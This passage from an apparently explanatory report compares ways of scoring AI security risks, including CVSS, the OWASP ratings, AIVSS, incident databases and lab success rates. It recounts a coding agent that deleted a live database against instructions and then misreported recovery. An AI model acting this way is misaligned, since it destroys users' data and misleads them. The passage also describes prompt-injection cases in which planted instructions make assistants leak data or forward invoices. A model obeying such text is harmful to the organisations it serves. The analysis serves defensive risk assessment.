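Nagaraja and Bahsi instead keep CVSS and score attack routes, much as Bitton and colleagues did. Their example is a hospital assistant that can look up patient records. To make it leak a record, an attacker must first control what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone else's messages, and then inject an instruction. Scoring both steps shows where a defence would block several routes at once. But some steps have no published flaw with a CVSS score, so the researchers had to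 rely on assumptions for those.

### The same threats under two formulas

Moia and colleagues also scored their 52 threats with the OWASP Risk Rating, a method from the foundation behind the Top 10 lists. The rater gives a mark from 0 to 9 to each of eight likelihood factors, including the attacker's motive and the chance of detection, and four technical impact factors. The average for each group is low if it is below 3, medium from 3 to just under 6, and high from 6 up. A grid then combines the two levels into one label. Moia and colleagues also multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 81.

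| Threat | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP Risk Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Making the system run the attacker's code | 8.3, high | 60.8, critical |
| Instruction manipulation | 7.6, high | 20.7, high |
| Exploiting software the model depends on | 7.5, high | 48.9, critical |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 5.3, medium | 13.4, low |
| Poisoning the training data | 4.2, medium | 32.2, high |
| Getting users' data out through the model | 3.1, low | 24.4, high |
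| Membership inference | 3.1, low | 7.9, low |

The two methods agreed on the label for 29 of the 52 threats, while the OWASP label was higher for 17 and lower for six. The rankings differed more than the labels did. Instruction manipulation ties for third by CVSS score but for twenty-fourth by the OWASP product. Extraction ranks above poisoning on one list and well below it on the other.

The same team scored both lists using the same imagined attacks, so the differences come from the methods. The clearest case is extracting users' data through the model. The OWASP method includes "loss of accountability", meaning how hard it would be to trace the attacker, and Moia and colleagues gave this the full 9 marks, more than half of the threat's total for impact. CVSS has no such question. Without that question, the OWASP impact would have been low and the threat's label medium instead of high.

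Neither list can serve as a ranking for a particular organisation. The team assumed that every system had the relevant weakness and left out business impact because it varies between companies. Extraction therefore gets a low rating under the OWASP method, although it may be the biggest threat to the used-car site. Moia and colleagues describe the scores as their own interpretations, meant as a reference and not as exact measurements.

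### A severity score for AI agents

OWASP now has a newer system for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

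AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The rater gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of the ten factors, which include whether the agent can act without a person's approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The formula requires a CVSS 4.0 score, so the 3.1 scores in Moia and colleagues' review cannot be used.

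In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant over a long series of conversations until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The ten factors add up to 6.5 and the multiplier is 0.97, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 5.0. With no defences, the final score is 7.1, which is high.

When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because the agent's freedom is the main problem and limiting it will help more than fixing the underlying flaw. This advice suits a small organisation such as the letting agency, which could follow it by switching off a feature.

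AIVSS works less well for ranking risks. OWASP scored one example for each of ten risks. The CVSS scores ranged from 2.1 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores ranged only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of them were critical. OWASP advises users to treat scores within the same band as equal, which leaves those seven risks tied for first place. Apart from ties, the new formula changes the order of only one pair of risks.

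Evidence of real attacks has little effect at the top of the scale. OWASP's example of tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9. If the flaw were purely theoretical, it would still score 9.7. The rater's opinion of the defences matters far more, because rating them "strong" multiplies the whole score by 0.67. This caps the score at 6.7, which turns any critical risk into a medium one. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and says the designers chose it by consensus.

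OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 about how severe the ten risks were. The contributors' ranking was quite different from the formula's, as five of the risks show.

| Risk | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS | Contributors' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the agent's tools | 9.4 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
| Agent uses permissions it should not have | 8.7 | 9.7 | First |
| One agent's failure spreads to others | 7.1 | 9.4 | Near the bottom |
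| Unsafe control of critical systems | 6.9 | 9.2 | Just behind first |
| Manipulation of the agent's goals | 2.1 | 7.1 | Just behind first |

Goal manipulation ranks last by the formula but near the top in the survey, and OWASP's separate Top 10 for agents lists the corresponding risk as number 1. The choice of example explains much of the gap, because the assistant in the goal manipulation example has no tools and can only give bad answers. The tool misuse example also begins with an attacker feeding instructions to an agent, but that agent can write and run code. Prompt injection thus scores 7.1 in the first example and 9.9 in the second, mostly because the agents have different permissions.

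The survey also gives only a tentative ranking, because the average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31 per cent of the available range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but averages are also close when experts disagree and their high and low ratings cancel out. The published summary does not include enough information to tell which happened.

### How far raters disagree

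Moia and colleagues did not expect their scores to vary much if somebody repeated the analysis with the same information. But changing a single answer can move a threat into another severity band. If a rater judged instruction manipulation to be a complex attack, its CVSS score would fall from 7.6 (high) to 6.4 (medium). If the chatbot were on a public website and needed no account, the score would rise to 8.6.

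Research on ordinary software flaws suggests that such differences are common. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the system's questions inconsistently even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already rated. Attacks on language models are newer and less familiar, so there is little reason to expect better agreement about them.

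The benefit of training is not straightforward. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared how accurately people with different security education and work experience scored software flaws. Accuracy depended more on a person's particular mix of skills, including knowledge of the system, than on specialisation or years of experience. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a consultant with a long career will score its chatbot correctly. An office manager who knows which folders the chatbot can open has part of the necessary knowledge, but probably not enough to judge how complex an attack is.

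### The case against multiplying ratings

Even if every rater agrees, the ranking of threats can depend on which numbers stand for the ratings. "Low, medium, high" is an ordinal scale, which puts ratings in order without fixing the distances between them. Suppose that one threat has high likelihood and low impact, and another is medium on both. If low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3, multiplying likelihood by impact gives the first threat 3 × 1 = 3 and the second 2 × 2 = 4. If high is 5 instead, the ratings keep the same order, but the first threat scores 5 and overtakes the second.

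The risk analyst Tony Cox set out the best-known version of this objection in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against impact, like the one in the OWASP Risk Rating. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and that it can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Matrices do worst when frequent risks are mild and rare ones severe, as with the online shop's doctored photographs and leaked customer list. Cox argued that they can then be worse than choosing at random.

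In Moia and colleagues' results, one threat has a higher product of likelihood and impact than another but a lower label. Planted text that stops an assistant from doing its job has a likelihood of 5.75 and an impact of 5.75, for a product of 33.1. Both averages are just below 6, the threshold for high, so its label is medium. Getting users' data out through the model has a likelihood of 6.5 and an impact of 3.75, for a product of only 24.4, but its label is high because its likelihood is above 6. If the raters had scored the attackers' motive for the first threat as 4 instead of 1, its likelihood would have been 6.1 and its label would also have been high.

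The same objection applies to the other formulas. OWASP warns users of AIVSS not to average scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 does not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10. But the formula itself adds up ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1, which treats a partly autonomous agent as exactly half as worrying as a fully autonomous one. The analytic hierarchy process is easier to defend because its experts judge how many times more one thing counts than another, provided they can mean "three times as hard" literally.

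Defenders of these scales reply that a rough shared scale is better than none. Without one, people may set priorities according to who is loudest in the meeting or what was in last week's news. Most of the CVSS users Wunder and colleagues surveyed knew about its problems and still found it useful. A scale also makes people write down their answers, so a colleague can object to a specific one. Arguing about whether the chatbot needs a login is much more productive than arguing about whether the risk is a 7 or an 8.

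This reply is convincing for the questions but much less so for the totals. A wide gap between totals is probably meaningful if it remains after a change to any one answer, but not if it depends on a single answer. OWASP is working on a companion to AIVSS that uses decision trees, in which the answers lead directly to a course of action. This avoids multiplication, although experts still have to choose the questions and decide where each answer leads.

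## Records of real incidents, and how OWASP combined them with a vote

Unlike severity formulas, votes and expert scores, records of real incidents should show what attackers have actually done. The best-known attempt to use them is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, a list of risks for software built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP ranked earlier editions only by a vote of practitioners. For the August 2026 edition, it combined the vote with thousands of incident records, and the two gave very different results for prompt injection, the risk at the top of the list.

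### How OWASP ranked the ten risks

ReversingLabs, a software security company, interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson, about the method. Wilson's team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases, which list flaws in software, and from a database of harm involving AI. The team then built classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) to group the records by type of risk, and 6,639 records, or 86 per cent, had enough detail for this.

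The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to change a risk's position when opinion and evidence differed widely. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to use. When the project produced its first list, the risks were purely theoretical.

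In its announcement of the list, OWASP (2026) confirms that the project tested the vote against thousands of incidents, but does not mention the weights. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, gives the ten entries in this order:

| Place | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
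| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching people or places it should not |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Too many tools, permissions or too much autonomy |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data sets, add-ons or platforms |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with data or a model, including during later training |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up huge bills, stop the service or copy the model |
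| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong answers believable enough for a person or program to act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and other material that users are not meant to see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the search that chooses which documents a model reads |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it |

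The list covers only language models, so it leaves out the online shop's doctored refund photographs and the used-car site's valuation model. It has no separate entry for extraction, which OWASP counts as one consequence of unbounded consumption. The list is meant for models that are one component of an application, while OWASP's separate Top 10 for agents covers systems that act by themselves. Many small organisations have something in between, such as an email assistant that drafts replies and sometimes sends them.

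### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk, but it would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's account that quotes the OWASP document often, reports that misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top by incidents, the widest gap on the list.

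Both the vote and the incident records supported placing sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. These are probably the most reliable placings on the list, but they could still be wrong. Practitioners read about well-known incidents before they vote, so the two kinds of evidence are not fully independent.

The disagreement over misinformation is partly about what the list is for. Many failures in this category involve no attacker. In July 2025, for example, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. A security specialist might reasonably leave this incident out of a ranking of attacks, while the owner of the database would want it near the top.

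The security company Mend, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, concludes from the gap that the most expensive failures are those without an attacker. The incident counts do not support this. They show that such failures are common in the records, but they give a wrong answer that wasted ten minutes the same weight as one that lost a company its database. The vote may have the opposite bias, rating attacks above plain mistakes, because many of the people who work on AI security sell protection against attackers. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, points out that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company.

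### The weights alone do not produce the published order

OWASP gave the vote three quarters of the weight and incidents one quarter, but that description leaves open what it multiplied by those weights. The simplest possibility is each threat's rank. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and outside the top ten by incidents, so eleventh at best. If it ranked eleventh, its weighted average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower number is better. If it ranked twelfth, the average would be 3.75.

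If disclosure came second in both the vote and the incident ranking, which would fit the reports that the two agreed about it, its average would be 2. If excessive agency came third in both, its average would be 3, and prompt injection would be third on the list, behind both of them. For prompt injection to stay ahead of disclosure, disclosure would have had to come ninth or lower by incidents, which would contradict the reports of agreement.

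The same rule works well for misinformation, which finished seventh. Tenth place in the vote and first by incidents would give an average of 7.75, and ninth and second would give 7.25. Averaging places could therefore explain misinformation's rank, but not why prompt injection is still at the top.

OWASP could instead have averaged scores, which would have preserved the size of the winner's lead. In this invented example, the vote and the incidents both give scores out of 100.

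| Risk | Vote | Incidents | 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 90 | 75.0 |

Prompt injection stays first here because its lead in the vote (30 points) is more than a third of its deficit on incidents (80 points). If disclosure had scored 75 in the vote instead of 70, its total would have been 78.75, enough for first place. This rule therefore produces the published order only if prompt injection's lead in the vote is large enough.

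A rule based on scores would also not necessarily give incidents a quarter of the influence. If voters give all ten risks similar scores, the vote barely separates them, and the incidents determine most of the order despite their smaller weight. This could plausibly happen, because the average ratings in OWASP's survey about AI agents were close together.

The project leaders may also have made an exception for prompt injection. Invicti says it kept first place despite the incident data mainly because of the strength of existing defences, which suggests that somebody reviewed the result and made a judgement. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance between the two weights determined every final placing. Both accounts could be true only if the formula happened to give the same answer as the judgement.

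Neither of them gives the formula, nor does Respan or OWASP's announcement. Without it and the two sets of scores, an outsider cannot reproduce the order or check whether a slightly different weighting would have changed it. If incidents had a weight of 30 per cent, for instance, disclosure would come first in the example above, by 76 to 73.

For a small organisation, the exact order of the top three may not matter much, because taking away a chatbot's permissions reduces the first and third risks, and often the second. The project leaders' main advice, as Invicti quotes it, is to build the system so that "when the model is fooled", nothing important breaks.

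Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, disagrees with this advice. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps, and he would prefer faster detection of failures to more approval steps. This is a serious argument for a software firm whose agents repair their own code, but it has little force for a letting agency whose rented chatbot makes no repairs and which has nobody monitoring it outside office hours.

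### What the databases count as an incident

Several organisations keep public records of problems with AI, but they count different things. The AI Incident Database collects harmful events, mostly from news reports. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, lists flaws in software products, including those no attacker has used. The table compares these two with four others.

| Database | What one record describes |
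|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An event in which an AI system harmed somebody or came close to it |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | An event that software has picked out of the news |
| AIAAIC | An incident or public controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation |
| National Vulnerability Database | A published flaw in a software product |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A weakness or failure of an AI system |
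| MITRE ATLAS case studies | An attack that somebody observed or demonstrated |

A successful prompt injection against a letting agency's chatbot fits none of these very well. If the agency set up the chatbot badly, the product itself may have no flaw for the National Vulnerability Database to list. If no journalist hears about the attack, the databases that rely on news will miss it. An airline chatbot that invents a refund policy makes a much better news story, and the customer who received the wrong answer has good reason to publicise it.

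Some collections combine several of these databases. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a free data set, draws on all six, along with company blogs, threat reports and academic papers. Besides real attacks, its definition of an incident includes published software flaws, attacks that researchers have demonstrated and the findings of security testers. It also has an entry for each test in garak, a program that checks language models for weaknesses, although these entries describe types of attack and involve no victim.

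The data set contained 7,725 records when its publisher announced it in June 2026, 11 more than the 7,714 that OWASP used. The counts are close, but the published accounts of OWASP's method do not name this data set and describe a narrower range of sources. It would also be a strange basis for the high count of misinformation, because the data set's rules exclude harms that involve no security problem, at least those that concern only fairness or bias.

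Still, the definition of an incident matters, because a count of every record in the data set would mix real attacks with reports of vulnerabilities and explanations of attack methods. Each entry has a category, such as "real-world" or "research", and a label for how carefully it was checked. Anyone who wants to know what attackers have done can filter out the demonstrations, although entries checked only by a program may have the wrong category.

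OWASP's mix of databases has a similar problem. Misinformation ranked near the top, and most of its records probably came from the database of AI harms, because vulnerability databases list faulty software rather than wrong answers. A different balance between the two types of database would presumably have changed the incident ranking, even if the same incidents had occurred.

### Why prompt injection has so few records

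The OWASP document attributes the low count to what it calls a defence effect. In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it argues that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". By this reasoning, the count would rise if teams stopped taking the risk seriously.

Effective defences can keep the number of incidents low even when a threat is serious. Smallpox no longer kills people because vaccination eliminated it, but the virus is still dangerous. The same effect could also explain the high count for misinformation, if teams worried less about wrong answers and so did less to prevent them.

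But this explanation doesn't fit disclosure well. Practitioners ranked disclosure second and have presumably worked hard to prevent it. If effort keeps a risk out of the records, disclosure should have ranked low by incidents, but it ranked high. To keep the explanation, OWASP would have to show that defences against injection work much better than defences against disclosure. That is hard to believe, because Vassilev and colleagues found that no defence stops injection completely.

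Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the models' detection doesn't explain the low count of recorded incidents. The defences around the models could still explain it, for instance if injections often succeed but the model has no permission to do anything harmful. Such attacks would leave no public record, so the defences would in fact be lowering the count.

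The effect also depends on who is defending. OWASP's argument concerns mature security teams, but most of the businesses using or considering AI in the UK breaches survey had no security practices for it yet. If defences were the whole explanation, these businesses should suffer many successful injections, and the databases should contain many such incidents. They don't, so either attackers are ignoring these businesses or the incidents are going unrecorded.

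Under-reporting is therefore a strong rival explanation. Attackers intend injections to go unnoticed. If a stranger's email makes a manager's AI assistant forward invoices to an outside address, the manager may never find out, and a manager who does has little reason to tell anyone. As an invented example, if one in fifty successful injections and half of all serious wrong answers became public, 100 recorded injections would represent 5,000 real ones, while 500 recorded wrong answers would represent only 1,000. A difference in reporting can thus reverse a ranking.

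Another possibility is that the records do contain many injections, but under other names. A single attack can involve several of OWASP's ten risks. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the risks in three rings: ways into a system, weaknesses that make an attack worse, and final harms. Excessive agency, which turns a successful injection into a dangerous action, is in the middle ring.

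One of OWASP's own examples shows why incidents are hard to classify. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes a passage about attackers who plant instructions in a support ticket or feedback form. An employee's AI assistant later reads the instructions and uses the employee's permissions to copy out a database that the attacker could not have opened. A classifier could label this as prompt injection because the attack began with planted instructions, as excessive agency because the assistant had too much access, or as disclosure because data leaked.

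News reports and company statements usually begin with the harm. A headline such as "Firm leaks customer data" leaves out any planted instruction, and the firm may not know there was one. Classifiers working from such texts would record injections as disclosure or excessive agency. That would produce the low count for injection and high counts for the other two that OWASP found.

The classifiers set aside 1,075 records for lack of detail. If each record received one label, a risk in eleventh place had at most an eleventh of the 6,639 records, or 603. So if most of the records set aside were prompt injections, prompt injection could have been among the most common risks instead of outside the top ten. There is no particular reason to think that they were, but reports of an attack that victims barely understand may well lack detail.

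These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Defence effect | Injections succeed much more often against weakly defended systems than against similar systems with strong defences |
| Under-reporting | Insurers and incident investigators know of many injections that never became public |
| Databases built for other purposes | The share of injections differs widely from one type of database to another |
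| Wrong or incomplete labels | People who reread the records find injections filed under other risks |

The easiest test would be to reread some of the records. Two people could take 300 of the 6,639 at random and note every risk that each record involves, instead of choosing a single label. If 60 of the 300 involved an injection, the true share would be about 20 per cent, give or take 4.5 percentage points. That is far above 9 per cent, the most that an eleventh-placed risk can have had, so labelling would explain much of the gap. If only 20 involved an injection, labelling would not explain much of it. Anyone could try something similar with *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, where each record can already have several OWASP labels and the method of attack is listed separately.

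Splitting the same sample by source could show whether the type of database matters. Public records alone cannot separate the defence effect from under-reporting, because both result in fewer public records. Separating them would require private logs from many organisations, showing how many injections attackers attempted, how many worked and which defences were in place. A large supplier of hosted chatbots might have such logs. Since its customers use the same model, it could compare those who limit the chatbot's permissions with those who don't.

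Until somebody does this, the defence effect is a plausible guess that lets the result of the vote stand despite the low count. A high count would have confirmed that injection was the biggest risk, and OWASP interpreted a low count as evidence that defences were holding it back, so it is hard to see what count would have moved injection from first place. The low count is still no reason for a small organisation to feel safe. If the defence effect is real, an organisation without defences is in more danger than the records suggest, and if incidents are under-reported, every organisation is.

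### Why a count is not a likelihood

OWASP uses incidents only to adjust a ranking, whereas *CORTEX* (2025), a framework for scoring the risks of AI systems, uses them to estimate likelihood. It sorts more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of technical weakness and assigns a higher likelihood to groups that appear more often. It then multiplies likelihood by impact and adjusts the result for the law, the system's technical exposure and the setting in which people use it. It repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs (Monte Carlo simulation) to show how far the score could vary.

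Ranking attacks by how often they appear in incident records appeals to an organisation without specialists because nobody has to guess how likely an attack is. But an attack's frequency in a database is its share of the recorded incidents. If 9 per cent of the records concern a certain attack, a given system does not necessarily have a 9 per cent chance of suffering it this year. If every type of attack became twice as common, the shares would stay the same while everybody's risk doubled.

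The rate of attacks is their number divided by the number of systems that could have been attacked and by the length of time. Suppose there are 600,000 customer-service chatbots and 20,000 models that screen documents, and in one year a database records 60 attacks on the chatbots and 20 on the screening models. The yearly rates are 1 in 10,000 for chatbots and 1 in 1,000 for screening models. The owner of a screening model would therefore face ten times the risk of a chatbot's owner, even though the database records three times as many attacks on chatbots.

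Nobody knows how many systems are exposed. Even the share of UK businesses that use AI varies between official surveys, and a business may have one chatbot or thirty. The number is also growing, so a rising count of incidents may only mean that more people have bought chatbots. Monte Carlo simulation does not solve this, since varying a biased count at random gives a range of biased results.

Incident records also differ widely in how much harm each one represents. In August 2025, attackers stole digital keys belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot that Salesloft rents to other businesses. Many of these businesses had connected the chatbot to their customer data in Salesforce. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers used the keys between 8 and 18 August to copy data in bulk, then searched it for passwords. Google's analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations may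 have been affected.

A database of incidents could count this as one event or as more than 700. It is also unclear how to classify it, because a supplier was compromised, customer data leaked, and the chatbot's keys gave access to more than some customers can have needed. But nobody had to trick a model, so by the definition of adversarial machine learning this was ordinary theft of access.

The case is still more useful to a letting agency than any count. The agency can find out in an afternoon which of its records the rented chatbot can open, and disconnect those the chatbot does not need, even though it cannot stop thieves from breaking into its supplier or estimate how likely that is.

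## Laboratory experiments: what attack success rates say about risk

Incident databases mostly record attacks that worked, so nobody can use them to calculate how often attacks fail. Laboratory researchers can count both successes and failures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If a researcher alters 200 photographs and a model misclassifies 150 of them, the rate is 75 per cent.

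An attack success rate is only part of an attack's likelihood, because it leaves out whether anyone would try. In a laboratory, the researcher always makes the attempt and decides what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Some tests count any wrong answer as a success, whereas a real attacker usually needs a particular one.

A ranking must also account for easier ways to get the same result. Suppose a fraudster wants the online shop to refund an intact vase. The fraudster could compute a tiny change to a photograph so that the shop's model detects a crack, or send a photograph of somebody else's broken vase. Even if the computed change works 75 per cent of the time, the shop's losses will depend mostly on the second method.

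An attack's success rate doesn't measure its impact. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Both systems could have the same success rate in a test.

### What researchers choose to attack

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool for ranking attacks on a single system. The tool takes its success rates from a data set of published attacks that the researchers built. They searched leading journals and conferences for papers published since 2010, then had ChatGPT-4o extract each attack, the model it targeted, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the success rate. A paper that tests two versions of an attack in each of two fields produces four records.

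Computer vision (models that interpret images) accounts for 56 per cent of the publications, and cybersecurity for 21 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the records are attacks on integrity, which make a model give wrong outputs. Only 4 per cent are attacks on availability, which slow a system down or stop it working. In 52 per cent of the records, the attacker has full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack). The rest are "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker sees little more than the model's answers.

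Ranking by number of records would therefore give integrity at least twenty times the weight of availability. But the records reflect what researchers found interesting or easy to study. Image models and image collections are convenient targets because they are freely available. A small firm may worry more about strangers running up its chatbot bill, a risk that OWASP placed sixth on its 2026 list.

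An average of published success rates can misstate an organisation's risk because it depends on how many papers study each kind of attack. In an invented example, ten papers test attacks on models that screen photographs. Six assume full knowledge of the model (white-box access) and report a success rate of 95 per cent, while four assume only query access and report 35 per cent. The average is 71 per cent, but for an online shop whose customers can only query its model, the relevant figure is 35 per cent. If researchers published ten more white-box papers with the same result, the average would rise to 83 per cent, although the shop's risk would not have changed.

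Sorting the records by how much the attacker knows would help if enough records remain. Attacks on a used-car valuation model may have few close matches, and results for image models are a doubtful substitute. Researchers also have more reason to publish successful attacks than failed ones, which probably raises the average success rates.

Shapira and colleagues found that in every field, digital attacks, such as editing an image file, succeeded more often than physical ones, such as placing a printed pattern in front of a camera. The digital rates apply to the shop's refund photographs, which arrive as files, but would exaggerate the risk to its security cameras.

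Some of the records are also wrong. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave each an accuracy score. The average was 0.8, which could mean that most records contained a small mistake or that a fifth of them were useless. A wrong success rate could change the order of a ranking, though a wrong publication date would do little harm.

### Attackers in papers and attackers outside them

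Many laboratory attacks use gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect the model's output. Calculating them directly requires access to the inside of the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database for attacks that used gradients and found none. They also ran the study of a phishing detector in which attackers had cropped and blurred images. Those tricks had been known for decades, and most of the other pages that confused the detector were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers said they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

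They also described how Facebook detects spam. The first layers of the system block mass attacks, including attempts to probe it with many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and few messages reach the large neural networks in the last layer. An attacker has to get past all the layers and doesn't get immediate feedback, so a laboratory test of the last model alone would overstate the attacker's chances.

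Laboratory measures of effort can also mislead. Researchers usually count queries, assuming that an attack with fewer queries takes less effort. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. Both teams also relied on their own expertise, which a query count doesn't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of people's work.

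*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the access that papers assume attackers have with the access that 271 practitioners reported. Only 4.1 per cent gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, but 34.6 per cent gave them enough for black-box evasion. The next table compares the number of queries outsiders could make with the number that published attacks needed. About 19 per cent of practitioners did not answer.

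| Queries | Practitioners who allowed this many | Evasion papers | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Most evasion papers fall in the query range that practitioners reported second least often, after the very highest. This mismatch is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or there is none. Together, the last three rows show that about 24 per cent of practitioners allowed at least 1,000 queries. Reducing the requirement to 100 queries would raise the share only to about 29 per cent. For a small organisation, whether outsiders can query the model at all matters more than the exact number of queries an attack needs.

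The mismatch is larger for poisoning. A review cited in the same study covered 16 poisoning papers. The attacks altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data in 13 of them and more in the other three. Only 6.6 per cent of practitioners said that outsiders could access their training data. A success rate from an experiment that corrupts a fifth of the data does not indicate the risk for a firm that trains on its own invoices. It may be more relevant to a firm that collects its examples from public websites. Nearly half of the practitioners also adapted other people's models, which somebody could have poisoned earlier.

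### When a cheaper attack will do

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude from this gap that most companies should not pay for a "robust" model, one trained to resist altered inputs. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

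They calculate when the extra mistakes are worth accepting. Let A be the normal model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all mistakes are equally serious, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy. If the normal model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the loss must be under 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05 per cent accurate, before counting the cost of training.

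This result depends heavily on assuming equal costs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same calculation allows a loss of about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the difference can be much greater. For example, a borrower approved by mistake may repay the loan, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

They then judge how realistic each type of attack is, given what the attacker knows.

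| Attack | Attacker has little or partial knowledge | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extraction, or recovering training data | Solvable by other means | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |

"Impractical" here means the attack takes too much effort to be worth attempting. An attacker who knows everything about a hospital's model could alter a scan to change a diagnosis, but anyone with that much access could more easily alter the medical record. Malware authors can likewise disguise their programs with ready-made tools instead of computing an attack on the antivirus model. Attackers who know less also succeed less often. In one set of experiments the paper cites, attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for attacks with full knowledge.

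The argument is convincing for evasion by expert attackers, but the table is less reliable as a general ranking. Its probabilities are the researchers' own judgements. They report finding no real case of poisoning by an attacker with little knowledge, and suggest this is because such attacks are difficult. But they had excluded cases that relied only on human effort, including Tay, even though a chatbot that posts abuse embarrasses its company just as much when the attackers didn't use an algorithm.

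Their case against treating model theft as a likely threat also has exceptions. They argue that a thief could usually build a model instead of stealing one, and that copying a translation service would mean repeating the attack for thousands of language pairs. Neither argument applies to the used-car site, whose competitors lack its sales records and need to copy only one valuation model. The table has no row for prompt injection.

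Laboratory tests with powerful attackers are still useful, because a defence that withstands a powerful attacker should also withstand weaker ones. In the 2025 version of their paper, Raff and colleagues ask for more realistic benchmarks alongside such tests. They note that researchers have no ready-made benchmarks for studying attacks on an entire system.

### Attacks get cheaper

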